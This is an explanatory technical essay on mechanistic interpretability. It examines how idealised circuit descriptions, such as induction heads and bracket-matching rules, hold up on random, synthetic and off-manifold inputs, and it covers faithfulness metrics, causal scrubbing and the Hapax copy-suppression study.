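# Idealised circuits and the networks that implement them, on inputs and activations outside the training data

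## What a circuit description claims, and how inputs and activations leave the training data

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable constants, called weights. Training changes the weights in small steps until the outputs fit a set of examples. Nobody writes down the procedure that the finished network uses to turn an input into an output. Mechanistic interpretability is research that tries to recover this procedure from the weights and the activations, which are the intermediate values the network computes.

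Mechanistic interpretability usually produces circuits. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) define a circuit as a subgraph of the network's computation, made up of some of its components and the connections that carry information between them. Researchers then attach a short algorithm to the components, such as "find the earlier copy of this token and repeat what followed it". The resulting account is an idealised circuit. The implemented network is the function that the trained weights compute on every input and activation that anyone could supply.

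Researchers fit and check idealised circuits mostly on inputs that resemble the training data. But the network also produces outputs for random strings, board positions that cannot arise in play, and activations that an experimenter has set by hand. The idealised circuit and the network can behave differently in these cases.

### The parts of a transformer, and the tools

Most circuit descriptions concern transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words (in a model of a board game, each move can be a token). It turns every token into a vector, a list of numbers, and this vector begins the residual stream at that token's position. Each layer reads the stream and adds to it. If h is the stream as it enters a layer, then, leaving out a rescaling step, the layer computes

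h′ = h + Attention(h)

and passes on

h′ + MLP(h′).

The stream at the end is therefore the first vector plus everything the layers have added. A final matrix converts this sum into logits, one score for each possible next token, and a higher logit means a higher probability.

The attention part consists of several attention heads that run in parallel. At each position, a head computes a query and compares it with the keys from that position and all earlier ones. The better a key matches, the more the head copies from the key's position into the current one. Attention heads are the only parts of the network that move information between positions. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) works at each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, puts each resulting number through a nonlinear function, and multiplies by a second matrix. The numbers between the two matrices are the MLP's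 neurons. A common nonlinear function is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero.

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read some property from the activations, such as the colour of a square on a board. High accuracy shows that the information is present, but not that the network uses it. A powerful enough probe may also compute the property from other information in the activations. To check for this, researchers train the same probe on random labels and compare the two accuracies.

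Activation patching tests whether a network uses an activation. The researcher runs the network on one input, stores an activation or part of one, writes it into a run on a different input and sees how the output changes. Ablation removes a component's contribution by replacing it with zero, an average, or a value from a random input.

A single activation vector usually encodes many properties at once. A sparse autoencoder is a second network trained to approximate such vectors as sums of a few directions from a large dictionary. Researchers then label each direction by looking at the inputs that activate it. Training minimises the average reconstruction error on activations from some body of text, so the dictionary depends on that text.

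### Four claims inside one description

A circuit description usually contains several claims. Suppose a language model has to continue "The siege lasted from 1641 to 16", and a researcher says that an attention head copies the 41 to the last position and later MLPs raise the logits of all endings above 41. The output claim is that the model favours endings above the starting number. The representation claim is that the residual stream at the last position contains the starting number. The computation claim is that the named head put it there. The use claim is that the later MLPs read the number from there and the completion depends on it.

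Each of these claims can hold while another fails. A model that favours endings from 90 upwards, whatever the prompt, satisfies the output claim for sieges that began in 1641, 1655 or 1688 without making any comparison, but the claim would fail for a siege that began in 1697. If a probe recovers the 41 perfectly from the last position but the MLPs use some other copy of the number, the representation claim is true and the use claim is false. If the number reaches the last position through other heads, the computation claim fails, although patching the number still changes the completion in the expected way. The output claim can fail even if the named components do exactly what the researcher says they do, because another component, such as one that favours round numbers, may outweigh them on certain prompts.

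Each claim needs a different test. Running the model on new prompts tests little beyond the claim about output. A probe gives evidence about representation, ablating the named head about computation, and patching the number at the last position about use. When a description fails outside the training data, it matters which test it failed, because its other claims may still hold.

### Unusual inputs, unreachable states, off-manifold activations

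The training distribution is the set of inputs a network was trained on, together with how often each occurred. An input is off-distribution if training included no, or almost no, inputs of its kind. A new input isn't necessarily off-distribution, since nearly every long sentence is new. A string of random tokens is off-distribution for a model of English because the training data contained almost no such strings.

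An unreachable state is one that cannot occur in the world the network models, such as a board game position to which no legal sequence of moves leads. If a network takes the board as input, an experimenter can give it such a position directly, and the position is then also an off-distribution input. Othello-GPT is a transformer that receives only lists of Othello moves. No list of legal moves leads to an unreachable position, so the experimenter has to write the position into the activations.

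The activation vectors that natural inputs produce occupy a small region of the space of possible activation vectors. This region is called the data manifold, and an activation is off-manifold if no natural input produces it.

An unreachable board position is different from an activation that no game produces, although experimenters often create unreachable positions by editing activations. Suppose that a layer records which squares of the board are occupied but not the colours of the pieces. An unreachable position that differs from a reachable one only in its colours then produces the same, ordinary activation at that layer. Conversely, if we take the activation from a normal game and multiply by fifteen the part that marks one occupied square as occupied, a probe still reads the same legal position, but no game produces that activation. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing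 Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, mention patching experiments that multiply feature values by up to fifteen.

An input can also be unusual without producing unusual activations. If a model's early layers discard the difference between capital and small letters, text in aLtErNaTiNg capitals will produce ordinary activations in its later layers. Conversely, ablating an attention head on an ordinary sentence can push the later layers' activations off the manifold that training data produces.

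### An input outside the range: x² beyond 3

A small network fitted to f(x) = x² shows what can happen to a description when only the input is unusual. The network has one input, x, and a single layer of ReLU neurons, and is trained on examples with x between −3 and 3. Each neuron contributes a line with one bend, so the network's output is a chain of straight segments, which can follow the parabola closely inside the training range. Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026), in *Exactness at Inference*, trained such networks with up to twelve bends, and the error fell from 0.399 with five training points to 0.052 with 150. Anyone who checked the result only on that range would find "squares its input" a good description.

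Past the last bend the network continues as a straight line. The parabola has height 9 and slope 6 at x = 3, so a network that has fitted it well leaves the range along roughly

9 + 6(x − 3) = 6x − 9.

At x = 4 this gives 15 where the description gives 16, a difference that might be mistaken for noise. At x = 10 it gives 51 where the description gives 100. The gap is (x − 3)², so it grows as x moves away from 3.

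Adding training points between −3 and 3 does not fix this. A network with finitely many ReLU neurons has finitely many bends, so its graph must eventually become straight. *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (2020) proves that two-layer ReLU networks trained by gradient descent quickly become nearly linear along any direction out of the training range. Networks with other nonlinear functions fail in other ways. Rocha and colleagues found that a network of sigmoid neurons, whose outputs are bounded, levelled off near 20 on one side and 23 on the other. A network with GELU, a smooth variant of ReLU that is common in transformers, reached only about 1,100 at x = 200, where the square is 40,000.

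Whether a network fails outside its training range depends on how well the target function matches what the network can compute. The function |x| consists of two straight lines with a bend at zero, and a ReLU network trained on data from both sides of the bend reproduces it with essentially no error, however far outside the range x is. For x², the computation claim was false even inside the range, because the network adds up line segments and never multiplies x by itself. The output claim still held there, so checking only outputs inside the range would not have shown that the computation claim was false.

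The straight-line picture may not fully apply to language models. Rocha and colleagues limit it to networks with unbounded outputs and no normalisation. They also cite work by Kang and colleagues in which networks with high-dimensional inputs drifted towards a constant output as the inputs became less like the training data. Experiments are needed to find out what a large transformer does outside its training data.

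### An edited activation: (1, 0) where the data gives (t, t)

For an example with activations, suppose that a layer has just two, a and b, and that they are equal on all natural data. Every activation vector then has the form (t, t), and the data manifold is the diagonal of the plane. The next layer computes a readout, which is a weighted sum of a and b. With weights (1, 0) it returns a, with (0, 1) it returns b, and with (½, ½) it returns their average. On the diagonal, all three readouts equal t, as does any other readout whose weights add up to one, such as (5, −4). These readouts therefore cannot be distinguished using any amount of natural data.

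One input gives (a, b) = (0, 0) and another gives (1, 1). Suppose an experimenter believes that a carries the information, and patches the first run by copying in a from the second and leaving b unchanged. The patched activation is (1, 0), which no input produces.

| Weights of the readout | On natural data (t, t) | On the edited activation (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | t | 1 |
| (0, 1) | t | 0 |
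| (½, ½) | t | ½ |

If the network's real readout is (0, 1), the patch has no effect, and the experimenter may conclude that the next layer doesn't use this information, when in fact the layer depends on it completely, through b. Probes have the same problem. A probe trained on the diagonal may learn the weights (1, 0) and be right every time on natural data, even though the network uses (0, 1).

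Edits of this sort easily move activations off the manifold. Grant and colleagues prove this for natural activations that fill a disc of radius r. Combining the horizontal coordinate of the point at the right-hand edge with the vertical coordinate of the point at the top gives a point r√2 from the centre, outside the disc. They extend the argument to every shape of manifold except boxes aligned with the axes. They also measured a shift away from the natural activations in three common methods, one of which replaces activations with their sparse autoencoder reconstructions.

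Whether a surprising result at (1, 0) counts against a description depends on which claim the experiment was meant to test. Every readout in the table satisfies "the next layer returns t", which is a claim about natural inputs. "The next layer reads a" is a claim about the weights, and in this example only an activation off the diagonal can test it. An experiment that stayed on the manifold would avoid strange results but couldn't settle whether the next layer reads a.

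Some departures from the training data don't change the output. With the readout (½, ½), the edited activation (1, 0) and the natural activation (½, ½) both give ½. Grant and colleagues call such cases harmless for many claims about what the network does overall. They worry about edits that produce the expected output through a pathway that stays inactive on all natural data.

### What a faithfulness score covers

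Faithfulness is the degree to which a circuit or description reproduces the full network's behaviour on a stated set of inputs. The plainest measure is output match: how often do the two give the same top prediction, or how far apart are their probabilities? For circuits in language models, researchers often ablate everything outside the circuit and use the logit difference, the margin by which the correct answer's logit exceeds that of a chosen wrong answer. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, give the score as a percentage:

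100 × (margin with the circuit alone) / (margin in the full model).

Loss recovered is more usual when a reconstruction, such as a sparse autoencoder's, stands in for the real activations. Loss measures how badly the model predicts, and the score is

(ablated loss − loss with the reconstruction) / (ablated loss − original loss).

If the original loss is 3.0, the loss with the reconstruction is 3.2 and the loss with the component ablated is 5.0, the score is (5.0 − 3.2)/(5.0 − 3.0), or 0.90. If a harsher ablation raises the ablated loss to 10.0, the same reconstruction scores (10.0 − 3.2)/(10.0 − 3.0), or about 0.97.

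Researchers score intervention tests by success rate. They change an activation that supposedly represents some variable, use the idealised algorithm to predict the new output, and count how often the network's output matches. The success rate is the most direct evidence on the use claim, but it covers only the edits the researchers chose to make.

All of these scores are averages over a chosen set of inputs. A circuit that recovers 150% of the margin on half of the prompts and 50% on the other half still averages 100%. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) warns that aggregate scores can mask failures on single inputs, and cites a finding by uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso that circuits generalise poorly to adversarially chosen examples. The scores can also fall below 0 or above 1. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports that, of 59 circuits that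 one automated method found with 5% of a model's connections, four scored zero or less on the kind of data used to find them, so they did no better than the fully ablated model.

The choice of ablation also matters. Miller and colleagues note that replacing activations with zeros or noise can take a model far from its usual activations, while averages and values from other inputs keep it closer. But an average removes only what varies across the chosen prompts. If every prompt is about the dates of a siege, the average still contains the information that a year comes next, so the circuit receives this information without having to compute it. On other kinds of prompts, the same components would have to work without it.

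Even a test on ordinary prompts may produce unusual activations. Once the rest of the network is ablated, the components inside the circuit receive inputs that they never normally receive. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms*, call this context distortion. They compared pairs of circuits of equal size and asked whether the more faithful one also agreed better with the full model's answers on held-out prompts. For circuits from four automated methods, the more faithful circuit agreed less well in 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs. On a year-comparison task like the siege example, with circuits that they had deliberately altered, the rate was 4.4% when they replaced ablated activations with values from other prompts and 53.4% when they replaced them with zeros. Their held-out measure also relies on ablation, with values from other prompts, so it doesn't measure the undisturbed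 network either. However, restoring selected original signals reversed 96 of 100 persistent errors selected for the test, which is fair evidence that the distortion contributes to them.

A high score therefore supports a description only for the prompts, ablation and measure used to compute it. To learn how well the description holds on other inputs, researchers have to compute the score again on those inputs. *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues, 2024) did this with models trained to continue computer code. They simplified one attention head at a time and counted how often the simplified model made the same prediction as the original. Agreement was consistently higher on Java, the language of the training data, than on JavaScript, PHP and Go.

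## Induction heads on random and synthetic token sequences

An induction head is an attention head that helps a language model continue a repeated sequence. If token B came right after token A earlier in the text, the head makes the model more likely to predict B the next time A appears. Researchers write this rule as [A][B] … [A] → [B]. The rule doesn't depend on which tokens A and B are, so it should work as well on random tokens as on English.

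### How two heads carry out the rule

Suppose a model splits the name Dursley into three tokens, D, urs and ley. If the name has appeared once in a text that now stops at "Mrs Durs", the current token is urs and the natural continuation is ley.

The circuit consists of two attention heads in different layers. The earlier one, a previous-token head, attends from each position to the one before it and copies that token forward. The residual stream at the first "ley" then encodes both "ley" and the fact that "urs" came before it.

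The later head is the induction head. Its query comes from the current token, urs, and its keys come from the marks, so the query matches the key at the first ley, where the mark is urs. The head then copies the token at that position, which raises the logit of ley.

For this circuit, the output claim is that the logit of B goes up. The representation claim is that the residual stream at B's position contains A. The computation claim is that the previous-token head put A there, and the use claim is that the induction head reads A there to find B.

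The circuit needs two layers because an attention score depends only on what the residual stream holds at the two positions involved. In the first layer, the stream at ley holds nothing about urs, so no head can give ley a higher score for following urs. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, studied 34 transformers and found that the one-layer models never developed induction heads. When they changed the architecture so that every head could blend the previous token's key into the current one, one-layer models too became much better at using earlier text to predict later text.

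A network can also implement the same rule with a different mechanism, which changes the computation claim but not the output claim. Olsson and colleagues saw evidence in GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, that an earlier head finds previous occurrences of the current token and copies their positions to the current token. The induction head then shifts these positions forward by one and attends there.

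### A definition that rests on random tokens

In large models with MLPs, researchers struggle to trace a head's mechanism through the weights. Olsson and colleagues therefore defined induction heads by what they do on a sequence of random tokens followed by the same sequence again. An induction head must have two properties there:

- Prefix matching: the head attends to earlier tokens that came right after a copy of the current token (or of the last few tokens).
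- Copying: the head's output raises the logit of the token it attends to.

Researchers score both properties on a continuous scale. For prefix matching, Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, use a sequence r₁ r₂ … rₛ r₁ r₂ … rₛ₋₁ and the formula

score = (1/(s − 1)) × the sum over i from 1 to s − 1 of A(s + i, i + 1),

where A(p, q) is the attention from position p to position q. At position s + i the current token is rᵢ. Its earlier copy is at position i, so the token to repeat is at i + 1. A score of 1 means that the head always puts all its attention on the right token.

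A head can be good at prefix matching but bad at copying. Olsson and colleagues describe one head in a 13-billion-parameter model that scored 0.85 for prefix matching but only 0.20 for copying. Another head in that model scored 0.75 for prefix matching and 0.89 for copying.

Using random tokens rules out learned word associations. In ordinary text, a head might promote "sat" after "cat" because the words often occur together, without having matched an earlier "cat". Random tokens have no such associations, so a head that still predicts the right continuation must be using the repetition.

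But a repeated random sequence is outside the training distribution. Unlike most idealised circuits, the simple rule for induction heads is therefore best supported on synthetic strings, and the doubt is about what the same heads do on natural text.

The essay *Some common confusion about induction heads* argues that repetition is almost the only pattern left to exploit in random tokens. A head that does something complicated on natural text may therefore fall back on induction, and a test on random tokens would then show this fallback rather than the head's usual behaviour.

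There is some evidence for this. The head with the low copying score helps with translation on natural text. When a sentence is repeated in English, French and German, the head attends to the word in the earlier versions whose meaning should come next, even when the word order differs. Olsson and colleagues tested another induction head on lines such as "March snake: 0" and "blue cherry: 3", where the digit depends on whether the line pairs a month or a colour with an animal or a fruit. About 65% of this head's attention went to earlier lines of the right type. Olsson and colleagues suggest that the heads apply the same rule to more abstract properties of tokens, with exact copying as a special case, but they could not work out the mechanism in a model of this size. In GPT-2, several heads that score highly on both tests also play different roles in a circuit that completes sentences with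 a name.

The test can miss heads too. A comment under *Some common confusion about induction heads* reports heads in GPT-2 small that depend heavily on distant context but have low induction scores. Nobody had established what those heads do.

Predictions on natural text also show clear signs of the rule, including in the mistakes. Olsson and colleagues compared a model's predictions on the first paragraph of *Harry Potter* before and after the stage of training in which induction heads appear. Afterwards the model was much better at completing "Dursleys", which had already appeared in the passage, but worse at the first "Mrs Potter". Both earlier uses of "Mrs" came before "Dursley", so the model now predicted that name again. This is the error the rule would produce, but the comparison covers a single passage and the whole model, so it doesn't show which heads were responsible.

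### Exact lookup and softmax attention

The rule describes a lookup that finds the match and returns the token there, whereas an attention head takes a weighted average over all the positions it can attend to. Softmax sets the weights by raising e to the power of each position's match score and dividing each result by their sum, so the weights are positive and add up to one.

Suppose that one position matches with score s and the other n − 1 positions have score 0. Since e⁰ = 1, the attention on the match is

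eˢ / (eˢ + n − 1).

For s = 8, eˢ is about 2,981. With 100 positions, the match gets 2,981/3,080, or 0.97, of the attention. With 10,000 positions, it gets 2,981/12,980, or 0.23. The match's score is the same in both cases, but with 10,000 positions the many small weights elsewhere add up to more than the weight on the match. These figures illustrate the formula and are not measurements of any model.

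To keep 0.97 of its attention on the match among 10,000 positions, the head would need a score of about 12.6. The score has to grow with the logarithm of the length to hold that share constant. If training has only produced scores large enough for short texts, the head will follow the rule less closely on longer ones.

The model may still predict B at 10,000 positions, because the match gets 2,981 times as much attention as any other single position. If the contributions from the other positions roughly cancel, the head still favours B, though only about a quarter as strongly as it did at 100 positions. They may not cancel if one token is very common. A token that filled 1,000 of the positions would receive about 0.08 of the attention.

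Softmax also matters when there are several matches or none. With two equally good matches among 100 positions, each gets 0.49, and if different tokens followed A each time, the head supports both. With no match, an exact lookup would return nothing, but the attention weights must still add up to one. In practice, some induction heads then attend to the first token of the text. Olsson and colleagues report that they forgot to put the start-of-text token at the front of the sequences for their copying score, and that some heads that matched prefixes on real data got unusually low scores. Those heads' attention to the first token may explain this.

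### Causal scrubbing on ordinary web text

Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, developed causal scrubbing to test circuit descriptions. If a description is right, some activations should make no difference to the model's behaviour. The researchers replace those activations with their values from another random input and check whether the behaviour stays the same. If the description left out something the network uses, the replacement destroys it and the loss goes up. Redwood also applied the method to a small model that classifies strings of brackets.

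*Causal scrubbing results on induction heads* (2022) examines a transformer with two layers of eight attention heads and no MLPs. Two heads in the second layer behaved like induction heads, and one in the first layer attended mostly to the previous token. The test text came from OpenWebText, a collection of web pages. The researchers kept only the positions where the current token was of a type for which repetition helps the model predict the next token better than it could from word-pair frequencies alone.

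On these positions the intact model had a loss of 0.160. When the two induction heads received a different text from the rest of the model, the loss rose to 0.213. The researchers scored each hypothesis by how much of this 0.053 gap it recovered.

The simple hypothesis, the circuit described above, has three parts. The induction heads' queries depend only on the current token. Their keys depend only on the previous-token head, which always attends exactly one position back. Their values, the content they copy, depend only on the token at the attended position. Tested together, the three parts recovered 35% of the gap. The researchers then relaxed the hypothesis in several ways.

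| Hypothesis | Queries only | Keys only | Values only | All together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple circuit | 51% | 79% | 90% | 35% |
| All first-layer heads contribute, through attention to the current and previous token that doesn't depend on the text | 76% | 86% | 97% | 62% |
| Queries and keys also use the token two positions back | 87% | 91% | 97% | 76% |
| The previous-token head, and three heads that attend to copies of the current token, run unchanged for queries and keys | 98% | 97% | 97% | 91% |
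| For queries, those three heads act as if they attended only to the current position | 97% | 91% | 97% | 86% |
| As in the row above, but for keys the previous-token head may behave differently at certain atypical tokens | 97% | 94% | 97% | 89% |

The description in the 91% row scores slightly higher than those in the last two rows, but it isn't the best one because it explains less about how the heads work. It leaves the normal behaviour of four heads unchanged, so it includes fewer claims that could turn out false.

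The atypical tokens in the last row show how a component's behaviour can differ from its label. In "I've", the previous-token head skips the apostrophe and attends from "ve" to "I". It also behaves unusually after "a" and "an", and at full stops. "Attends to the previous token" is a good summary of this head, but the exceptions are regular and affect the induction heads.

Loss recovered is not a true fraction, so the figure of 35% doesn't mean that about a third of the circuit is right. In every row of the table, multiplying the three shares gives the combined share to within two percentage points. For the simple circuit, 0.51 × 0.79 × 0.90 is 0.36. Errors in the three parts seem to compound, so a circuit can do badly as a whole even if most of its parts look nearly right.

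The matching is the weakest part of the simple circuit. Values computed from the attended token alone recovered 90%, while queries computed from the current token alone recovered 51%. The attended token roughly determines what the induction heads copy, but where they copy from depends on more than the current token.

Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research reports a more favourable result in a comment published with the paper by Olsson and colleagues. In similar two-layer models, he replaced the heads' attention patterns with idealised ones. For the previous-token head, attending only to the previous token recovered 99% of the increase in loss from ablating that head. For the induction head, attention to exact matches and to the first token recovered about 65%, and including matches of two tokens in a row added another 10%. This experiment tests where the heads attend, while causal scrubbing also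 tests which information produces that attention. The simple circuit may have done worse under causal scrubbing because that test is stricter. The two sets of figures have different baselines, though, so the comparison is rough.

All of these tests used ordinary text, the kind of data such models train on, so the simple circuit falls short even without unusual inputs. The choice of test positions also favoured the circuit, since the shares were lower when the tests included every token.

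### Several earlier matches

On a random sequence repeated once, each token in the repeat usually has one earlier copy, so the rule gives a single answer. In a longer text, the current token has often occurred many times with different successors, and the rule doesn't determine which of them to copy.

Saanum and Schulz (2025), in *Not all induction heads are created equal*, gave the language model Qwen2.5-1.5B a line from Shakespeare's *Richard III* repeated seven times. Among the induction heads in one layer, one attended mostly to the latest repetition, one mostly to the first, and one about equally to all of them. When the researchers scrambled the words of the third repetition, two of the heads almost stopped attending to it. Under the simple rule, they should have kept attending to it, because every word in the scrambled copy was still followed by another word.

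Saanum, Demircan and colleagues (2025), in *A Circuit for Predicting Hierarchical Structure In-Context in Large Language Models*, built sequences in which the simple rule cannot succeed. They took a few random tokens and arranged them into several fixed chunks, for example

a b c, b c a and c b a.

A sequence then contains these chunks many times in random order. In the second chunk a follows c, but in the third b follows c. A head that attends equally to every token that has followed c can't distinguish these two cases. The head must use tokens before the current one to identify the current chunk. A harder version groups the chunks into larger fixed sequences.

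Qwen2.5 models with 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters all learned to predict the sequences from context alone, although the sequences did not resemble natural language. The researchers first identified induction heads with the usual random-token test, then checked where these heads attended in the new sequences. Some heads, mostly in earlier layers, attended to successors regardless of chunk. Others, in later layers, increasingly favoured successors from the right chunk as the sequence went on. The random-token test had classified both kinds as induction heads.

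When the researchers ablated all the induction heads by zeroing their outputs, the two smaller models fell to chance, and the largest did much worse but stayed above chance. Zeroing the same number of randomly chosen other heads had little effect, so zeroing alone doesn't explain the drop. The models needed the induction heads for the task, even though the simple rule doesn't describe what those heads did.

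To find out how the heads chose, Saanum and colleagues trained probes on the output of every attention head to detect whether the current chunk was the same as the one before it. In the simpler sequences, the probes were right more than 90% of the time for several heads, which the researchers call context matching heads. One of these, in the 1.5-billion-parameter model, attends one position back, so in the idealised circuit it would be a previous-token head, which only marks each position with the token before it. Removing it from that circuit should stop a later induction head from finding successors at all.

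Instead, after the researchers ablated this head, an induction head in the next layer still attended mostly to successors of the current token, but it almost completely lost the ability to pick successors from the right chunk. Other heads must have been marking each position with the token before it. The ablated head seems to have carried information from further back, which it could do because earlier heads had already moved information along, one position at a time. This is evidence against a simple circuit of one previous-token head and one induction head. When the researchers ablated all the context matching heads, the models' predictions also became much worse, and the induction heads attended to the right chunk less often.

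The team also checked the 1.5-billion-parameter model on 16 short English prompts, each in two orders. One prompt mentions San Antonio with the Alamo, and San Francisco with the Golden Gate Bridge, then returns to the Alamo and stops at "I realized how much I liked San". A head that had adapted to the chunks attended more to Antonio, whereas a head that had not adapted attended about equally to both cities. This check is small and measures only attention, but its result agrees with those from the longer synthetic sequences and supports the suspicion that tests on repeated random tokens show only part of what an induction head does.

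### Models trained on repeating letters

In a much smaller study, an experimenter trained attention-only transformers with 5,000 to 10,000 parameters entirely on repetitive strings of 24 letters. Each string was a random block of six letters repeated four times, as in ABCDEFABCDEFABCDEFABCDEF. One model had two layers, and another had a single layer whose heads could mix each token's key with the previous token's key.

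General induction would have been enough for most of these strings, but the models also learned shortcuts that suit this data. A random letter follows itself only one time in 26, so the direct path from input to output lowered the logit of the current letter. Some heads also attended to recent letters and suppressed them, which helps when there are only 26 letters but would matter far less in a language model with tens of thousands of tokens.

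The experimenter found these shortcuts by studying the weights, and predicted from them that the models would do badly on blocks with doubled letters, such as AABBCC, because they suppress the letter that has to come next. The one-layer model's loss rose from 1.24 on random test strings to 2.31 on strings with doubled letters, and the two-layer model's rose from 1.40 to 2.31. Part of this may be due to the induction rule itself, since both A and B follow an A in AABBCC and matching one letter can't decide between them. These strings can occur in the training distribution, but only rarely, so an average over random test strings would hide the problem.

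The experimenter made another prediction for strings that training never included. Suppose that the first half of the string contains two different blocks, as in XYZRSTABCDEF. From the weights, the two-layer model seemed to search for the first copy of a letter's successor, so it should handle a continuation that repeats XYZRST. The one-layer model mostly copied from a fixed distance back, so it should do better with ABCDEF. The losses on the last 12 letters agreed with both predictions:

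| Continuation | One-layer model | Two-layer model |
|---|---|---|
| XYZRSTXYZRST | 0.99 | 0.73 |
| ABCDEFABCDEF | 0.73 | 6.42 |

A model that guessed evenly among 26 letters would have a loss of 3.26, so the two-layer model was confidently wrong on the second continuation. The clean rule would have predicted correctly once the first A had appeared, because B follows A, C follows B and so on, as in the first half of the string. Describing both models as "does induction" because they scored similarly on ordinary test strings would have missed this difference.

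The experimenter was less sure of the account of the two-layer model than of the others, and models this small may have little in common with large ones. But the description derived from the weights predicted failures that the general rule [A][B] … [A] → [B] could not have predicted.

### Training a model to copy less

Olsson and colleagues proposed that induction heads might account for most in-context learning, which is a model's ability to make better predictions by using information in its input, without any change to its weights. They included induction heads that match similar rather than identical tokens.

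"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" measured in-context learning by comparing the loss at the 500th token of a text with the loss at the 50th. The difference grew abruptly early in training, from less than 0.15 to about 0.4, in the same window in which induction heads appeared. In small attention-only models, ablating these heads removed almost all of the improvement. In small models with MLPs, the ablation evidence was only suggestive. No ablations were done on the largest models, so the argument for them rested mainly on the timing. The paper notes that some other change in the same period might have caused both the induction heads and the improvement.

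Şahin and colleagues tested the hypothesis by changing the training. Their method removes most of the reward for copying. They called it Hapax, after the linguistic term for a word that occurs only once in a text. Whenever a pair of neighbouring tokens has already occurred in the same context, the second token of the repeated pair doesn't count towards the loss. If "public static" appears twice in a piece of code, for example, the model still trains on the second "public" but not on the second "static". This excluded 31.7% of the 41.7 billion training tokens from the loss. A stricter version, which also counted very similar tokens as repetitions, such as "National" with and without a space in front, excluded 52.5%.

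The researchers trained models with a billion parameters in this way. To test copying, they gave each model 25 random tokens, repeated the first 24, and tested whether it predicted the 25th. At the end of training, accuracy was 66% lower than an ordinary model's, and 89% lower for the stricter version. The drop wasn't just the result of having fewer tokens to learn from. After 5,000 training steps, the ordinary model was right 93.7% of the time, compared with 93.5% for a control model that ignored the same number of tokens, chosen at random, and 13.3% for the Hapax model.

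Hapax also separated matching from copying inside the network. In the ordinary model, 12 of 128 heads at some point reached a prefix-matching score above 0.8, compared with one in the Hapax model. Six of the ten best-matching heads in the Hapax model lowered the logit of the token they attended to, compared with two in the ordinary model. A head's attention pattern is therefore weak evidence that it implements the whole rule of matching and copying.

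The researchers mainly wanted to know what would happen to other kinds of in-context learning, so they used 34 tasks where the model sees five examples and must produce an answer of the same type, such as the capital of a new country. Average accuracy was 19.5% for the Hapax model and 20.6% for the ordinary one. In some tasks, the correct answer appears among the examples, so a model can do well by copying it. When the researchers removed such examples, the Hapax model scored 22.1% and the ordinary model 15.1%. The Hapax model was better on 26 of the 28 tasks with a statistically significant difference. Among tasks where the answer always has to come from the prompt, it was worse on all but one of those with a significant difference.

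The models also learned to answer such questions at similar points in training. The Hapax model never showed the sudden improvement between the 50th and the 500th token, and it got worse by that measure. When Şahin and colleagues looked only at tokens that copying could not predict, the ordinary model showed no sudden improvement either, and the two models were statistically indistinguishable. The original measure mostly tracked repetition, which is common in natural text.

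This experiment is limited by low accuracy in both models, and the main results come from one training run of each kind, although two more runs and a comparison at 2.8 billion parameters showed similar trends. The Hapax model could still copy a little. Among tasks with significant differences, the stricter version did worse than the ordinary model on 17 of 24 when the answers could appear among the examples, and better on 16 of 26 when they could not. More importantly, a model can learn to do without a mechanism that another model relies on. The results show that these abilities can develop without the usual surge of induction heads, but ordinary models may still use induction heads for the same tasks. However, Şahin and colleagues cite earlier work by Yin and Steinhardt in which heads that carry information about the task mattered more than induction heads in ordinary models, and those heads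 also developed under Hapax.

Of the three claims, the one about copying held up best in ordinary models. Induction heads copy the token they attend to on random strings, and largely do so on natural text. The claim about matching held in a looser form, since many heads use several earlier tokens to choose between successors. Induction explains much of the benefit that models get from literal repetition, but Hapax makes it hard to maintain that in-context learning as a whole has to develop from induction.

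## Bracket-matching rules that agree on the training data and differ outside it

Researchers studying induction heads started from one simple rule and measured how closely networks follow it. A network trained to match brackets can get every training example right by following either of two rules, and only strings outside the training data can show which one it follows.

### A training set that fits two rules

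A string of parentheses is balanced if its opening and closing parentheses pair up correctly, as in `(())` or `()()`. The exact test reads the string from left to right and tracks the running depth. If o(j) is the number of opening parentheses among the first j symbols and c(j) the number of closing ones, the depth is

d(j) = o(j) − c(j).

A string of length n is balanced if d(j) is never negative and d(n) is zero. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (Li, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025) calls this rule Nested and compares it with a simpler rule, Equal-Count, which only requires d(n) to be zero.

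The two rules classify the string `))((` differently. Equal-Count accepts it because it has two parentheses of each kind, but Nested rejects it because its depth is −1 after the first symbol.

| String | Running depth | Equal-Count | Nested | Strings of this kind in the training data? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `(())` | 1, 2, 1, 0 | accepts | accepts | yes |
| `()))` | 1, 0, −1, −2 | rejects | rejects | yes |
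| `))((` | −1, −2, −1, 0 | accepts | rejects | no |

The rules disagree only on strings that have equal numbers of opening and closing brackets but in a wrong order. Of the 16 strings of length four, both rules accept two, both reject ten, and they disagree on the other four. At length 20 they disagree on 167,960 of the 1,048,576 strings, or 16%. Li and colleagues left all such strings out of the training data. Half of the training strings were balanced and the other half had unequal counts, so a network could label them all correctly with either rule.

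### What 270 networks learned

The researchers trained 270 small transformers to label strings of up to 40 parentheses as balanced or unbalanced. The networks had one, two or three layers and differed in their number of attention heads, random starting weights, data order and weight decay, which pushes weights towards zero during training. All of them reached at least 99% accuracy on new strings of the same kind as the training data.

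Each network then received 1,000 of the excluded strings. A network that follows Nested rejects all of these, and one that follows Equal-Count accepts them all. Sixty-six networks accepted every string, and 61 of these had a single layer. Only three networks rejected every string, but 28 rejected at least 90%, and all 28 had two or three layers. Many of the deeper networks accepted some strings and rejected others, so neither rule describes them exactly.

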